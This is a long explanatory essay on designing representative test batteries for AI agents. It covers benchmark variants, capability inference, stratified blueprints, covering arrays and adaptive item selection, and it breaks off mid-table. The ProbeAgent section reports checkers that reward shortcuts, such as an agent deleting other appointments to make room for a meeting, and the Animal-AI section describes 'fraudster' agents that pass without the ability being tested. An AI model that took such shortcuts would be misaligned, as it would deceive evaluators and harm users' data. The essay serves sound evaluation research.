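| Different sequences in 50 tasks | 30 | 50 |
| Different pairs of consecutive tools | 20 | 133 |
| Average edit distance between two tasks | 3.76 | 8.42 |
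| Type-token ratio | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Entropy of tool frequencies, in bits | 2.60 | 3.50 |

The 124% rise in edit distance is the least convincing of these gains, because long sequences need more edits than short ones and the new tasks have four times as many calls. Divided by the average length, the distance falls from 1.32 to 0.74. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different runs of two to six tools divided by the total number of such runs, is better evidence. More calls normally lower this ratio by giving more chances for repetition, but here it doubled.

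The new tasks exercise more combinations of tools, but that doesn't make them representative. The judge is instructed to accept sequences that are uncommon but plausible, and the method doesn't measure how often customers need each one. In one retail base task, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times because the sampled sequence required it, and the third time the customer's excuse is having closed the list by accident.

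The comparison of base and evolved tasks comes closest to separating variety from difficulty, because both versions have the same reference calls. For two agents in the airline and retail domains, evolution by Gemini-3 lowered success by 36% to 55%. Gemini-3-Flash's success in those domains dropped by 32% to 53% in total from the original tasks, so evolution could account for nearly all of that drop if the two agents in the comparison are typical. Evolution by GPT-5.2 lowered success by only 16% to 37%. Keren and colleagues chose Gemini-3 because its versions were harder, so the size of the drop is partly a result of that design decision.

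Their extension to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate applications, supports the same conclusion. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Original tasks | New base tasks | Hardened tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7 | 84.0 | 54.0 |

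Three agents scored higher on the base tasks in the second column than they did in the first, and Claude lost only 1.5 points, which suggests that new sequences alone were not enough to defeat these agents. All four then lost at least 24 points on the hardened versions.

This doesn't rule out an effect of variety. The base tasks may be clearer than the originals, which would offset any difficulty from unfamiliar sequences, and DeepSeek-3.1's jump from 42% to 84% is hard to explain otherwise. There were also only 24 original tasks, and each agent attempted each set once. A cleaner test would use the new sequences but keep the original benchmark's instructions and customers. Keren and colleagues don't report one, and their sampler ablations measure how many sequences the judge accepts, not how agents perform.

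Length is harder to classify. In all three domains, agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on tasks with long reference sequences than on tasks with short ones. Long requests are more difficult, but if real customers make them, a battery with hardly any also has a coverage gap.

These results are evidence that a high score on τ²-Bench doesn't carry over to long requests from awkward customers, even with the same tools and policies. Broken tasks probably don't explain this, because Keren and colleagues examined the 15 tasks that no pair solved and found all of them valid. How much this matters to an airline depends on how many of its customers behave like that. If they make up a share *x* of the work and the rest resembles the original benchmark, Gemini-3-Flash's reliability, with GPT-5.2 as the customer, is 0.82 − 0.26*x*, which would be 79% if *x* is a tenth and 69% if it is a half.

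### Varying one factor at a time

It is easier to see what changed in a comparison from robotics. LIBERO is a benchmark of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions to handle objects. It is close to *saturation*, the point at which the best systems score too high for a benchmark to separate them. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports average success rates on LIBERO between 96.52% and 98.10% for six models, and several of the gaps between models ranked next to each other are smaller than the variation between runs.

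*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters the same tasks along seven factors, such as the camera position, the lighting or the robot's starting state, to produce 10,030 variants. *RoboSeed* (2026) ran one robot-control model on both the original and altered tasks, with no extra training in between.

| Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.75% |
| All LIBERO-Plus variants | 80.03% |
| Changed lighting | 94.92% |
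| Changed background | 94.05% |
| Sensor noise | 90.19% |
| Changed camera position | 65.67% |
| Changed starting state of the robot | 60.77% |

The model copes well with new lighting and backgrounds, but it fails about a third of the tasks when the camera moves and even more when the robot starts from a different state. On one part of the standard benchmark, it had passed all 500 attempts. The usual formula would give a lower bound of 99.4% on its success rate, but the attempts covered only ten tasks, each repeated 50 times. On variants of those tasks, the model succeeded 83.4% of the time.

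The 80% average is no more representative than the 97%, because the number of variants of each type in LIBERO-Plus was a design choice. A factory with fixed cameras could ignore the camera variants, while one that moves its robots every day should weight those variants heavily. *RoboSeed* reports the results for each type separately, so both factories can reweight them for their own conditions.

### When the average hides the new tests

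Widening a battery helps less if a single score hides the individual results. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen even when analysts are careful. The study tests for *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight, using Animal-AI, a simulated 3D environment with tasks adapted from experiments on animals and children.

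The battery had three kinds of object-permanence test. In 359 *cup tests*, the agent sees a reward drop behind one of several screens and has to go to that screen. In 191 *grid tests*, the reward falls into one of up to twelve holes. In 36 *chick tests*, which come from an experiment with day-old chicks, the reward rolls away, the lights go out, and the reward turns left or right while the agent can't see it. When the lights come back on, only one side has a screen large enough to hide the reward.

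Burden and colleagues invented two "fraudster" agents that had no object permanence and went to the place where they last saw the reward. This works in every cup and grid test, because the reward is still where it disappeared, but in some of the chick tests it leads the agent into lava.

Suppose, for simplicity, that such an agent fails all 36 chick tests and passes everything else. It would score 93.9% (550 out of 586) on the object-permanence tests. The full battery of 2,188 tests also includes control tasks that need only skills such as steering and climbing ramps, and on the full battery the agent would score 98.4%. A group of tests can never lower a pooled score by more than its share of the battery, so failing every chick test lowers the full score by less than two points. An agent that had object permanence but failed at random 6% of the time would also score 94% on the object-permanence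 tests, but it would pass about 34 of the 36 chick tests instead of none.

The actual fraudsters scored 99% and 94% on the battery. Real agents can be just as uneven within a region. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) found that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, completed 68.6% of its tasks overall, but 100% on Apple's website and 35% on Booking.com.

### Inferring abilities instead of averaging

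Burden and colleagues did not rely on averages. They used a *measurement layout*, a statistical model that connects an agent's abilities to the demands of each test. In its simplest form,

P(success) = σ(*a*₁ − *d*₁) × σ(*a*₂ − *d*₂) × …

where *a* is the agent's level of an ability, *d* is how much of it the test demands, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two match. The terms multiply because good steering is no use to an agent that can't see the reward. From the pattern of passes and failures, the model works backwards to the abilities. If an agent handles difficult routes and long delays but fails when the reward is hidden, the likely cause is a lack of object permanence.

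To test the method, one team created 30 synthetic agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and a second team tried to infer those strengths and weaknesses from the results alone. The second team described about three-quarters of the agents correctly. The model also predicted results on unseen tests more accurately than the agent's average did for 21 of the 30 agents, and equally well for four.

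The model did worse than the overall average for the other five agents, which included both fraudsters. The second team concluded that both fraudsters had object permanence, the first with no weakness and the second with a slight bias to the left. For the first fraudster, the mean squared difference between forecast and result was 0.007 for the overall average and 0.026 for the model. A forecast of 99% for every test is very accurate on average, even though it is wrong on every test that would expose the agent.

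Burden and colleagues propose giving more weight to the tests that discriminate. When an agent does well on everything else, the chick tests should count the most. If the three groups counted equally, the simplified fraudster would score 67% instead of 94%. These weights serve a different purpose from those that match a battery to real work. A task that is rare on the job should get little weight in an estimate of reliability, but it can still be the best evidence of what the agent can do.

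The second fraudster passes 95% of the tests where its rule works and 25% of those where it doesn't. An agent that has object permanence and passes 95% of all tests is equally likely to pass a cup test, where the rule works, so 359 cup tests provide no evidence about which agent is being tested. On a chick test where the rule doesn't work, the fraudster fails 75% of the time and the other agent fails 5% of the time, so one failure favors the fraudster by 15 to 1. Two such failures raise the ratio to 225 to 1, as long as the control tasks have ruled out a simpler explanation, such as trouble with lava.

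This calculation is possible only because someone has already thought of the rule "go where the reward was last seen". The second team's layout had entries for how long the reward was hidden and how many hiding places there were, but none for whether the reward moved after it disappeared. More weight on the chick tests would probably have lowered the model's estimate of object permanence and led it to wrongly predict failures on the cup tests. The model was wrong in a similar way about an agent that could find hidden rewards only in cup tests. Those were the only object-permanence tests without platforms, so the model inferred that the agent had trouble with platforms.

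*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* also relies on a measurement layout to infer agents' capability levels. If the annotations of its test items leave out a demand that makes the real work hard, failures caused by that demand will show up in the layout as weakness in some other capability or as noise.

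## How is a representative battery built when the task space can be described?

A test battery for AI agents can be built in the same order as a nursing licensing exam, provided someone can list the ways in which the agents' tasks differ. Both can include only a small sample of the work, yet a pass has to justify letting the nurse or agent do all of it. Exam designers first study the job, then decide what share of the exam each part of the job should have, and then write the questions.

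Meeting scheduling is a convenient example. Suppose a company wants an agent to read its staff's requests, look at their calendars, and book or move meetings. It is fairly easy to name what makes a request difficult, and a program can check most results by reading the calendars afterwards.

### From a claim to a blueprint

The company should first write down the claim that the battery has to support. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, tell designers of licensing exams to start with a clear statement of purpose, and the *Credentialing checklist*, a guide to evaluating such exams, also puts purpose and scope before the questions. Claims that sound similar can require very different numbers of probes. Showing that the agent handles at least 95% of requests correctly in every main category takes many times more probes than showing that it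 handles at least 95% of requests correctly overall.

The decision that the result will inform also matters. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), US federal rules on job tests, warn that evidence good enough for a pass-or-fail decision may not be good enough for ranking candidates. A battery could show that two scheduling agents both score above 95% without showing which is better.

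Under the same rules, a content validity study should show that the test is "representative of important aspects of performance on the job". Evidence based on test content is one of five kinds of validity evidence in the testing profession's own standards, as Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014) explain in *Validity evidence based on test content*. The federal rules' legal standing is now disputed. A Justice Department opinion of June 2026 called them unlawful on the grounds that they encourage race-conscious decisions, and the federal personnel agency removed references to them from its hiring regulations (OPM, 2026). That dispute is about racial disparities in hiring, not about whether a test should resemble the job.

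With the claim settled, the company lists the factors that make requests hard and divides each into a few levels.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3–5 | 6 or more |
| Largest time difference | None | 1–5 hours | Over 5 hours |
| Calendars | Mostly free | Half full | Nearly full |
| Request | New meeting | Move a meeting | Set up a series |

Staff who schedule meetings can suggest most of these factors, and the agent's early failures will suggest others. The suggestions are worth testing, because people and models often misjudge why an agent failed. In *ProbeAgent*, a language model proposes a cause for a failure, and the system builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change things such as the domain, the data or the output format. The explanation counts as a pattern in the agent's behaviour if the same error returns in at least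 two-thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three. Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 20 met the standard. In 48 cases the error never returned, in 26 it returned too rarely, and the other 25 had too few siblings to judge. So if the scheduling agent fails on a large meeting, the company shouldn't assume that size was the reason until the agent has failed in the same way on other large meetings.

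The next step is to decide how often each kind of task should appear in the battery. NCSBN (2025), the organisation behind the US nursing licence exam, based its 2026 test plan on a 2024 "practice analysis" (a study of what nurses do at work), the judgement of expert panels, and feedback from its member boards. The plan gives each category of nursing work a percentage range. For example, safety and infection control gets 10% to 16% of the questions. According to Lecturio's *2026 NCLEX Test Plan*, a guide from an exam-preparation company, NCSBN repeats this review every three years. None of the ranges changed after the 2024 analysis, but NCSBN had to repeat the analysis to know that they were still right.

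The company can do its own practice analysis by drawing a random sample of last quarter's requests and labelling each one. With 400 requests, it would estimate the share of a stratum that makes up 5% of the work to within about 2 percentage points. A stratum that makes up only 0.5% has a 13% chance of not appearing in the sample, so the company should also ask its staff about awkward cases they remember. The sample also reflects only what people asked of whoever did the scheduling before. Once an agent can do it instantly, they may start making requests they would have been embarrassed to give a colleague.

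These estimates go into a *test blueprint*, a table that shows how much of the test covers each part of the subject. Four factors with three levels each make 81 combinations, which is too many to treat separately. The company might decide that the number of people and the state of their calendars matter most, and use those two to define nine strata. The other two factors then vary within each stratum as they do in real requests.

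| Share of requests | Mostly free | Half full | Nearly full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 30% | 18% | 7% |
| 3–5 people | 13% | 12% | 8% |
| 6 or more people | 2% | 5% | 5% |

Filling in this table from separate totals for each factor would give the wrong shares. Here 12% of meetings have six or more people and 20% involve nearly full calendars. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, but 5% of meetings actually have both features, perhaps because large meetings tend to include senior staff, who are always busy. Difficult features often occur together, and when they do, multiplying the totals underestimates the share of tasks in the hardest stratum.

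### How many probes each stratum needs

An agent has to pass 59 probes in a row to support a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, because the earlier formula for clean runs gives 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, just under the 5% allowed.

If the claim is about the company's requests as a whole, 59 requests drawn at random are enough. Such a sample would contain about three large meetings with nearly full calendars, too few to show much about how the agent handles them, and would have a 30% chance of containing no large meetings with mostly free calendars. If the claim is about every stratum, each one needs its own 59 passes, so nine strata need 531. Treating all 81 combinations as strata would take 4,779.

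Even these numbers of probes are enough only if the agent never fails. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time in every stratum clearly deserves to pass, but it has only a 7% chance of completing 531 probes without a failure. Allowing one failure in each stratum raises the requirement to 93 probes per stratum, or 837 in total, and gives this agent a 47% chance of passing. A company that wants to accept good agents reliably has to allow more failures and run even more probes.

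Deploying the agent only in the strata where it got a clean run would also make the test less reliable. If its true success rate were only 95% in all nine strata, there would be a 36% chance of a clean run in at least one of them by luck. Requiring a clean run in all nine avoids this problem, because an agent too weak in even one stratum then has at most a 5% chance of passing.

Most companies can't afford hundreds of probes for every stratum, so they have to choose how to divide a smaller number. The simplest way is to give each stratum its share of the real work, which makes the raw score an estimate of R, the agent's reliability on that work. The alternative is to test rare, costly strata more heavily and correct for it afterwards by weighting each stratum's result by its share *w*ₛ. If stratum *s* gets *n*ₛ probes, the variance of the weighted estimate is

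Σ *w*ₛ² *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ) / *n*ₛ

Because *w*ₛ is squared, uncertainty about a small stratum adds very little to uncertainty about the total. Suppose the agent is right on 60% of large meetings with nearly full calendars, which are 5% of the work, and on 96% of everything else. Its overall reliability is then 94.2%. The table shows the results expected from three ways of dividing 200 probes, with 95% margins of error in percentage points.

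| Probes for the other strata | Probes for the hard stratum | Expected raw score | Margin on the weighted total | Margin on the hard stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 10 | 94% | ±3.1 | ±30 |
| 140 | 60 | 85% | ±3.1 | ±12 |
| 100 | 100 | 78% | ±3.7 | ±10 |

Moving 50 probes to the hard stratum barely reduces the precision of the overall estimate, and it turns a nearly useless estimate for that stratum into a fairly informative one. Moving another 40 gains much less. However, the raw score can no longer be used without the weights, since the unweighted 85% underestimates the agent's performance by nine points.

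If the company cared only about the precision of the total, it would make *n*ₛ proportional to *w*ₛ√(*p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ)), which gives the hard stratum 23 probes. Whether to give it many more depends on how much loss each kind of failure causes. If a botched large meeting causes twenty times the loss of a botched ordinary one, the hard stratum accounts for 5% of the requests but 91% of the expected loss, so the agent's success rate there is the most valuable thing to know. Where all failures cause about the same loss, dividing the probes in proportion to the work is a good default, and it removes the risk that someone forgets to apply the weights.

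### Covering combinations with few probes

The nine-stratum blueprint leaves time differences and types of request to chance. Software testers have a way to test combinations of factors at least once that takes less work. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) centers on the observation that most software failures depend on very few conditions at a time.

Their example is a router that fails only when it uses a particular protocol and traffic exceeds a certain rate. Testing either condition alone would miss the fault, but any test that includes both would find it, whatever the other settings are. In one NASA application, a single factor was enough to trigger 67% of the failures. Up to two factors together accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%. In the other systems they describe, including a browser, a server and medical devices, combinations of four to six factors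 were enough to account for every failure.

A *covering array* is a set of tests that includes every combination of levels for any *t* of the factors. With *t* = 2, every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of every other factor. The four scheduling factors have 54 such pairs, since there are six ways to choose two factors and nine pairs of levels for each choice. One probe covers six pairs, and these nine probes cover all 54 exactly once:

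| Probe | People | Time difference | Calendars | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | None | Mostly free | New |
| 2 | 2 | 1–5 hours | Half full | Move |
| 3 | 2 | Over 5 hours | Nearly full | Series |
| 4 | 3–5 | None | Half full | Series |
| 5 | 3–5 | 1–5 hours | Nearly full | New |
| 6 | 3–5 | Over 5 hours | Mostly free | Move |
| 7 | 6 or more | None | Nearly full | Move |
| 8 | 6 or more | 1–5 hours | Mostly free | Series |
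| 9 | 6 or more | Over 5 hours | Half full | New |

The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Kuhn and colleagues show that 13 tests cover every three-way combination of ten on-off settings, which have 1,024 possible combinations. For ten factors with four levels each, 151 tests cover every three-way combination, where random testing would need more than 900. The number of tests needed to cover every *t*-way combination of *n* factors with *v* levels each grows in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n*, so adding factors requires few extra tests, but adding levels or raising *t* requires many. Finding the smallest possible array is computationally very hard, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, but free tools find arrays that are close to the smallest. These tools can also exclude impossible combinations. If the company had counted time zones instead of hours, for example,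 it would need to exclude meetings of two people in three zones.

The nine probes are good for coverage but don't represent the company's work. Meetings with six or more people make up a third of the array but only 12% of real requests. Suppose that 70% of requests involve no time difference and 10% involve one of more than five hours. Suppose also that 70% are for new meetings and 10% for a series, and that none of these percentages depends on the people or their calendars. The nine combinations in the array would then account for 19% of requests, and probe 1 alone for 15%. Weighting the probes wouldn't make the score representative, because the result would depend mostly on probe 1 and would still leave out the other 72 combinations.

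Covering every pair also leaves most three-way combinations untested, since the array contains only 36 of the 108. For example, it has no meeting of six or more people who are more than five hours apart and have nearly full calendars, although each pair of those conditions occurs (in probes 3, 7 and 9). An agent could handle any two of the conditions but fail when all three occur together, because no slot suits everyone and it has to decide whom to inconvenience. It would pass all nine probes and fail every such request. Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of software bugs, or more.

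The company needs 27 probes to cover all 108 three-way combinations. It can number the levels of each factor 0, 1 and 2, then use every probe whose four numbers add up to a multiple of three. Any three levels then determine the fourth, so each three-way combination appears exactly once.

The assumptions behind covering arrays suit conventional programs better than agents. A faulty line of code usually fails every time the program reaches it, so one test of a combination is enough. An agent's results vary from run to run, so nine passes out of nine support only the claim that its average success rate on those nine combinations is at least 72%. The rule that most failures involve few factors is also based on conventional software, and agents may behave differently. For example, an agent might fail a long request because of eight small complications that matter little alone or in pairs. Kuhn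 and colleagues also point out that testers have to divide continuous quantities into a few levels and need some way to know the right answer for every test. A level of "6 or more" people in a meeting may hide failures that begin only above 15.

A covering array is therefore most useful as a supplement to a random sample of requests. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to calculate the proportion of *t*-way combinations that a set of tests contains, even if the set wasn't designed for coverage. The company could use this method to find the pairs missing from its random sample, then write probes for them. It should leave the results of these probes out of the reliability estimate unless it knows how often the pairs occur in real requests. If the agent fails a probe, the company should test that pair more thoroughly.

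### Checking the probes and keeping them fresh

Within each stratum, the best source of probes is the company's own requests, with private details removed. Alternatively, a program can generate calendars with the right number of people and the right amount of free time. This takes little effort and supplies as many probes as the company wants, but generated calendars may lack the tentative bookings and meetings called "HOLD???" that make real ones confusing.

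Every probe then needs at least two validation runs, one in which a reference solution must pass and one in which a do-nothing agent must fail.

*ProbeAgent* gives unusually detailed evidence that these two runs aren't enough. The system used GPT-5.6 Sol to build test environments from existing benchmark tasks, and its records cover 1,451 build rounds. The two runs eliminated 349 candidates. A separate session of the same model, which could read the candidates but not change them, then reviewed the remaining 1,102 and rejected 638.

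| Problem found by the reviewer | Build rounds |
|---|---|
| A shortcut earns a pass without the intended work | 565 |
| The checker doesn't test the requested outcome | 323 |
| The checker demands something the instructions don't mention | 255 |
| The instructions leave out a rule the agent needs | 220 |
| The environment reveals its own solution | 51 |

A round could have several problems, so the counts overlap. Rewarded shortcuts, found in 39% of all rounds, are the most worrying because they lead directly to misleading passes. Running the reference solution and the do-nothing agent doesn't reveal these shortcuts, because neither would try one. For example, a scheduling checker that only tests whether a one-hour meeting now exists would pass an agent that deleted everyone's other appointments to make room.

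The 565 is a model's count and is unconfirmed, and the rate for careful human authors might be very different. The review also missed some faults. When the researchers checked 20 of the finished environments by hand, one had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong answer or an ambiguity about the required format. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of environments with either fault could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. A company that plans to require 59 straight passes can't accept a rate like that, since a single checker that rejects right answers would make a perfect agent fail.

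Companies could also try out new probes before counting them, as exam boards do with new questions. Every candidate for the nursing exam gets 15 "pretest" questions that don't count towards the score, according to ATI (2026), which prepares students for the exam. If strong agents fail a new probe that weaker ones pass, or if every agent gives the same "wrong" answer, someone should look at the checker before the probe counts.

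Validated probes lose value as people use them. A provider that sees a failed probe will fix the agent for that case, which improves the product but leaves the probe as weak evidence of how the agent handles similar requests. The company can publish a few examples to show the format, but it should keep the scored probes private, hold some in reserve, and replace part of the battery each time. Comparing success on old and new probes from the same stratum then gives only a rough check for memorisation, because with 60 probes of each kind and success rates near 90%, chance alone often produces differences of up to 11 points.

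Even with fresh probes, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. An agent with a true success rate of 95% has about a 5% chance of passing 59 probes in a row on its first attempt, but a 39% chance of doing so at least once if the provider can enter it ten times, with new probes each time. The company should limit the number of attempts or publish all of them.

The final report should list, for each stratum, the number of probes, the number of passes, the margin of error and the weight. Other companies can then substitute their own weights and recalculate the agent's reliability without running new probes. For example, the agent in the earlier table would be 82% reliable instead of 94% at a firm where large meetings with nearly full calendars make up 40% of the work instead of 5%. The report should also give the date of the frequency estimates, because the weights will be wrong once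 the work changes.

### Having a model build the battery

Each of these steps takes time from people who know the work, so researchers have tried using language models for some of them. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) presents ACE, in which a "scientist" model divides a domain into areas and the areas into capabilities, then writes tasks with reference solutions for each capability. For mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini produced ten areas, 78 capabilities such as solving linear equations, and 8,529 tasks, or about 109 per capability.

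The same model, o4-mini, also checked the tasks. Afkanpour and colleagues solved 180 of them by hand to test its judgments. Of the 159 tasks it had accepted, 158 were sound, but so were 14 of the 21 it had rejected. The check therefore discarded 8% of the sound tasks. That loss is harmless if it is random, but it would make the battery easier if o4-mini tended to reject problems it found difficult.

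Running 109 tasks for every capability is expensive when a domain has thousands of capabilities, so ACE tests some and predicts the rest. It converts each capability's description into a point, placing descriptions with similar meanings close together. It then fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the score at an untested point from the scores at nearby tested points and gives a variance for each prediction. One selection rule tests the capability with the highest variance next. Another tests the capability that would most reduce the average variance across the untested capabilities. Choosing tests by what they are expected to reveal is called *active learning*.

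In the experiment, ACE tested OpenAI's o3-mini on two random capabilities, then chose further ones from half of the 78. The researchers measured ACE's predictions on the other half. The two rules reduced prediction error about equally, but the second reduced the model's uncertainty faster. The comparison doesn't show how much testing either rule saves over a random order.

The formula for the variance at an untested point *z* also limits what the method can find:

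variance(*z*) = *k*(*z*, *z*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**k**

Here *k* measures how close two points are on the map, **k** holds the closeness of *z* to each tested point, **K** holds the closeness of the tested points to one another, and σ² is the noise in the scores. The formula doesn't include the scores, so they can affect the choice of the next test only if refitting the model changes the settings of *k* or the noise. A surprising failure therefore doesn't lead ACE to run more tests on nearby capabilities. In practice, the two rules spread tests across the map, much as a covering array spreads them across combinations of levels.

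The predictions are right only if capabilities with similar descriptions have similar scores. Afkanpour and colleagues state this assumption, and it seems reasonable for mathematics. But it fails in the cases that matter most for coverage gaps. For example, descriptions of the cup tests and chick tests of object permanence would probably be close in meaning, yet an agent that passes every cup test can fail the chick tests.

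ACE also assumes that the scientist model's list of capabilities is complete. In the experiments the list was fixed from the start, and adding capabilities during testing is left to future work. Each capability counts equally, so the results cover the list but don't reflect anyone's workload, though a user could weight the variances by how often each capability is needed. Many tasks within a capability were near-copies of one another, as Afkanpour and colleagues acknowledge, so the usual margins of error would be too narrow.

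*ProbeAgent* covers the task space more simply, by dividing it into cells, each a combination of categories such as a type of task and a type of data. It builds the next probe for the cell with the fewest probes, breaking ties at random. When it finds a new kind of failure, it builds sibling tasks to investigate, but after three in a row it must return to the emptiest cell. A more elaborate rule would weigh the benefit of exploring a neglected cell against that of returning to a productive one. The researchers calculate that with only about 30 probes, a standard bonus for exploring would outweigh any possible benefit from returning, so the two rules would make much the same choices. Building is slow, with up to five rounds or 30 minutes for each candidate, and few testing campaigns get far beyond 30 probes.

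TASTE, the method used to create the harder customer-service tasks, instead spread its probes across the task space by clustering tool sequences. This requires a list of tools and a sensible measure of distance between sequences.

ProbeAgent's probes can't support an estimate of an agent's reliability, because the system starts only from benchmark tasks that the agent has already failed. When the researchers tried twelve tasks from two versions of the SWE-bench coding benchmark, the agent solved six and the system couldn't build the other six, so none became a starting point. In 16 of the 22 agent configurations tested, five starting tasks produced about 94% of the groups of failures. An agent's failure rate on probes chosen this way could be very high even if it handled nearly all of its real work well.

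The cells come from the tester's stated goal and the starting tasks. Filling the emptiest cell first evens out coverage across those cells, but the rule never selects a kind of task that appears in neither source, because that kind has no cell. The scheduling company has the same problem if it forgets public holidays. It can fix this by adding a fifth factor because its task space is small enough to describe and revise, unlike domains whose factors nobody can list.

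## Can a few probes that predict the score replace probes that resemble the work?

A company that can't list everything that makes its work hard could instead build a battery from whichever inexpensive tasks best predict how agents will perform on that work. If the agents that solve the most visual puzzles also book the most meetings correctly, the company could test new agents on puzzles. This battery would have high *predictive validity*, the degree to which a test score predicts performance on the real work. But it would have almost no *content validity*, the degree to which a test's tasks are a fair selection from that work, which a blueprint is meant to ensure.

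Using a few probes to predict the score is attractive because agent benchmarks are expensive and their scores tend to rise and fall together. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering about a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. Researchers have used this overlap for years to shrink benchmarks. The paper describes earlier work in which one team made the large HELM suite a hundred times cheaper with little loss in the reliability of its rankings, and another kept only 3% of the questions in six benchmarks.

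### Why the most informative probes aren't a fair sample

Much of this work uses *item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In a common version, the chance that an agent passes a probe is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the agent's ability, *b* is the probe's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is its *discrimination*, which sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. As in the measurement layouts from the object-permanence study, an agent whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time, but this version has one ability instead of several.

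Testers estimate *a* and *b* from the results of many agents, then use them to estimate a new agent's ability. If *p* is the new agent's chance of passing a probe, the probe's *information* about that ability is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

Suppose a scheduling agent has an ability of 1 and every probe has a discrimination of 1.

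| Type of request | Share of the work | Difficulty | Chance of passing | Information per probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | −2 | 95% | 0.045 |
| Moderate | 20% | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Very hard | 10% | 4 | 5% | 0.045 |

One moderate request provides as much information as five or six of the others. An adaptive test, which chooses each probe based on the results so far, would therefore soon send almost only moderate requests. After 25 of them, the standard error would be 0.4, which would take about 73 probes if they were drawn in proportion to the work. Both counts assume that results on different probes are independent once ability is accounted for. As the LessWrong post *enough is enough measuring diminishing returns to benchmark* points out, this isn't true of real benchmarks, so extra probes add less information than the formula implies.

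The 25 moderate probes include none of the routine requests that make up 80% of the work. The tester has to estimate those results from the formula, which gives an overall reliability of 77%. Suppose the agent skips the calendar check whenever a request looks simple, and so gets only 60% of routine requests right. Its true reliability would be 52%, but the estimate would still be 77% because the tester sent no routine requests.

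### SecProbe: writing new tasks where measurement is poor

An adaptive test can only choose among existing tasks. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having language models write new tasks. Each task is a software project with planted security vulnerabilities. A coding agent has to find and repair them without breaking the project, and hidden tests then check whether the vulnerabilities can still be exploited.

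The researchers started with 150 tasks spread across types of vulnerability, programming languages and levels of difficulty. They fitted an item response model to the results of twelve agents (six models, each in two sets of agent software), then calculated an *information gap* at each level of ability:

gap(θ) = share of agents with ability near θ / information the tasks provide at θ

A large gap means that many agents have roughly that ability but the tasks measure it poorly. SecProbe then aims for next tasks with matching difficulty and high discrimination. If the pool has nothing suitable, it writes new tasks for about $0.64 each. After four more rounds, the pool had 353 tasks covering six programming languages and 151 types of weakness. The best agent fully repaired 28% of the tasks.

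Luo and colleagues' headline result is that SecProbe needs up to 29.5% fewer tasks than generating tasks without feedback. It reduced the largest information gap to 30% of its starting value with 244 tasks instead of 346. But this measures success by the quantity the method is designed to reduce. A better test used three models that had played no part in building or calibrating the pool. Adaptive selection reached the chosen precision with 140 tasks, compared with 181 for random selection and 194 for a fixed order. The researchers compared these results with each agent's estimated ability on all 353 tasks, so they show that a subset can replace the full pool but don't establish whether the pool represents real security work.

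An information gap is also different from a coverage gap. When SecProbe needs a task of a given difficulty, it picks the combination of vulnerability and software whose predicted difficulty is closest to that target, regardless of how common the combination is in practice. The broad first batch helps with coverage, but the later rounds aren't designed to improve it. Luo and colleagues warn that their synthetic tasks do not represent all deployed software and that success on them does not guarantee security.

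### PACE: predicting agent scores from cheap questions

SecProbe's tasks at least involve repairing code, but *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts scores on four expensive agent benchmarks from about 100 questions that need no agent. The benchmarks are GAIA, SWE-bench Verified (500 issues from SWE-bench that people have checked, though it still has defects), SWE-bench Multimodal (software issues with images) and SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a bug). At the prices *PACE* gives, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600. The candidate questions come from 19 other benchmarks, and most cost around a cent or less to run.

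For each target, PACE makes two lists of candidates:

- The *local* list ranks questions by how strongly models' results on them correlate with the models' ranking on the target. PACE ignores the sign, so a question that better agents tend to fail is as useful as one they tend to pass.
- The *global* list multiplies that correlation by the question's *leverage*, a measure of how much it contributes to the main patterns of difference among models across the whole pool. PACE finds these patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a large table into a few components.

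PACE takes the top questions from both lists until it has 100. It fits a linear regression to each group and combines the two predictions. The target benchmarks are small, so a few lucky passes could distort the weights. To prevent this, PACE repeatedly resamples the benchmarks' tasks when fitting the regressions. Without resampling, the average error rises from 3.8 points to 4.6.

Song and colleagues tested PACE on 14 models. They left out one model at a time, used the other 13 to choose the questions and fit the regressions, and then predicted the score of the model they had left out.

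| Target | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
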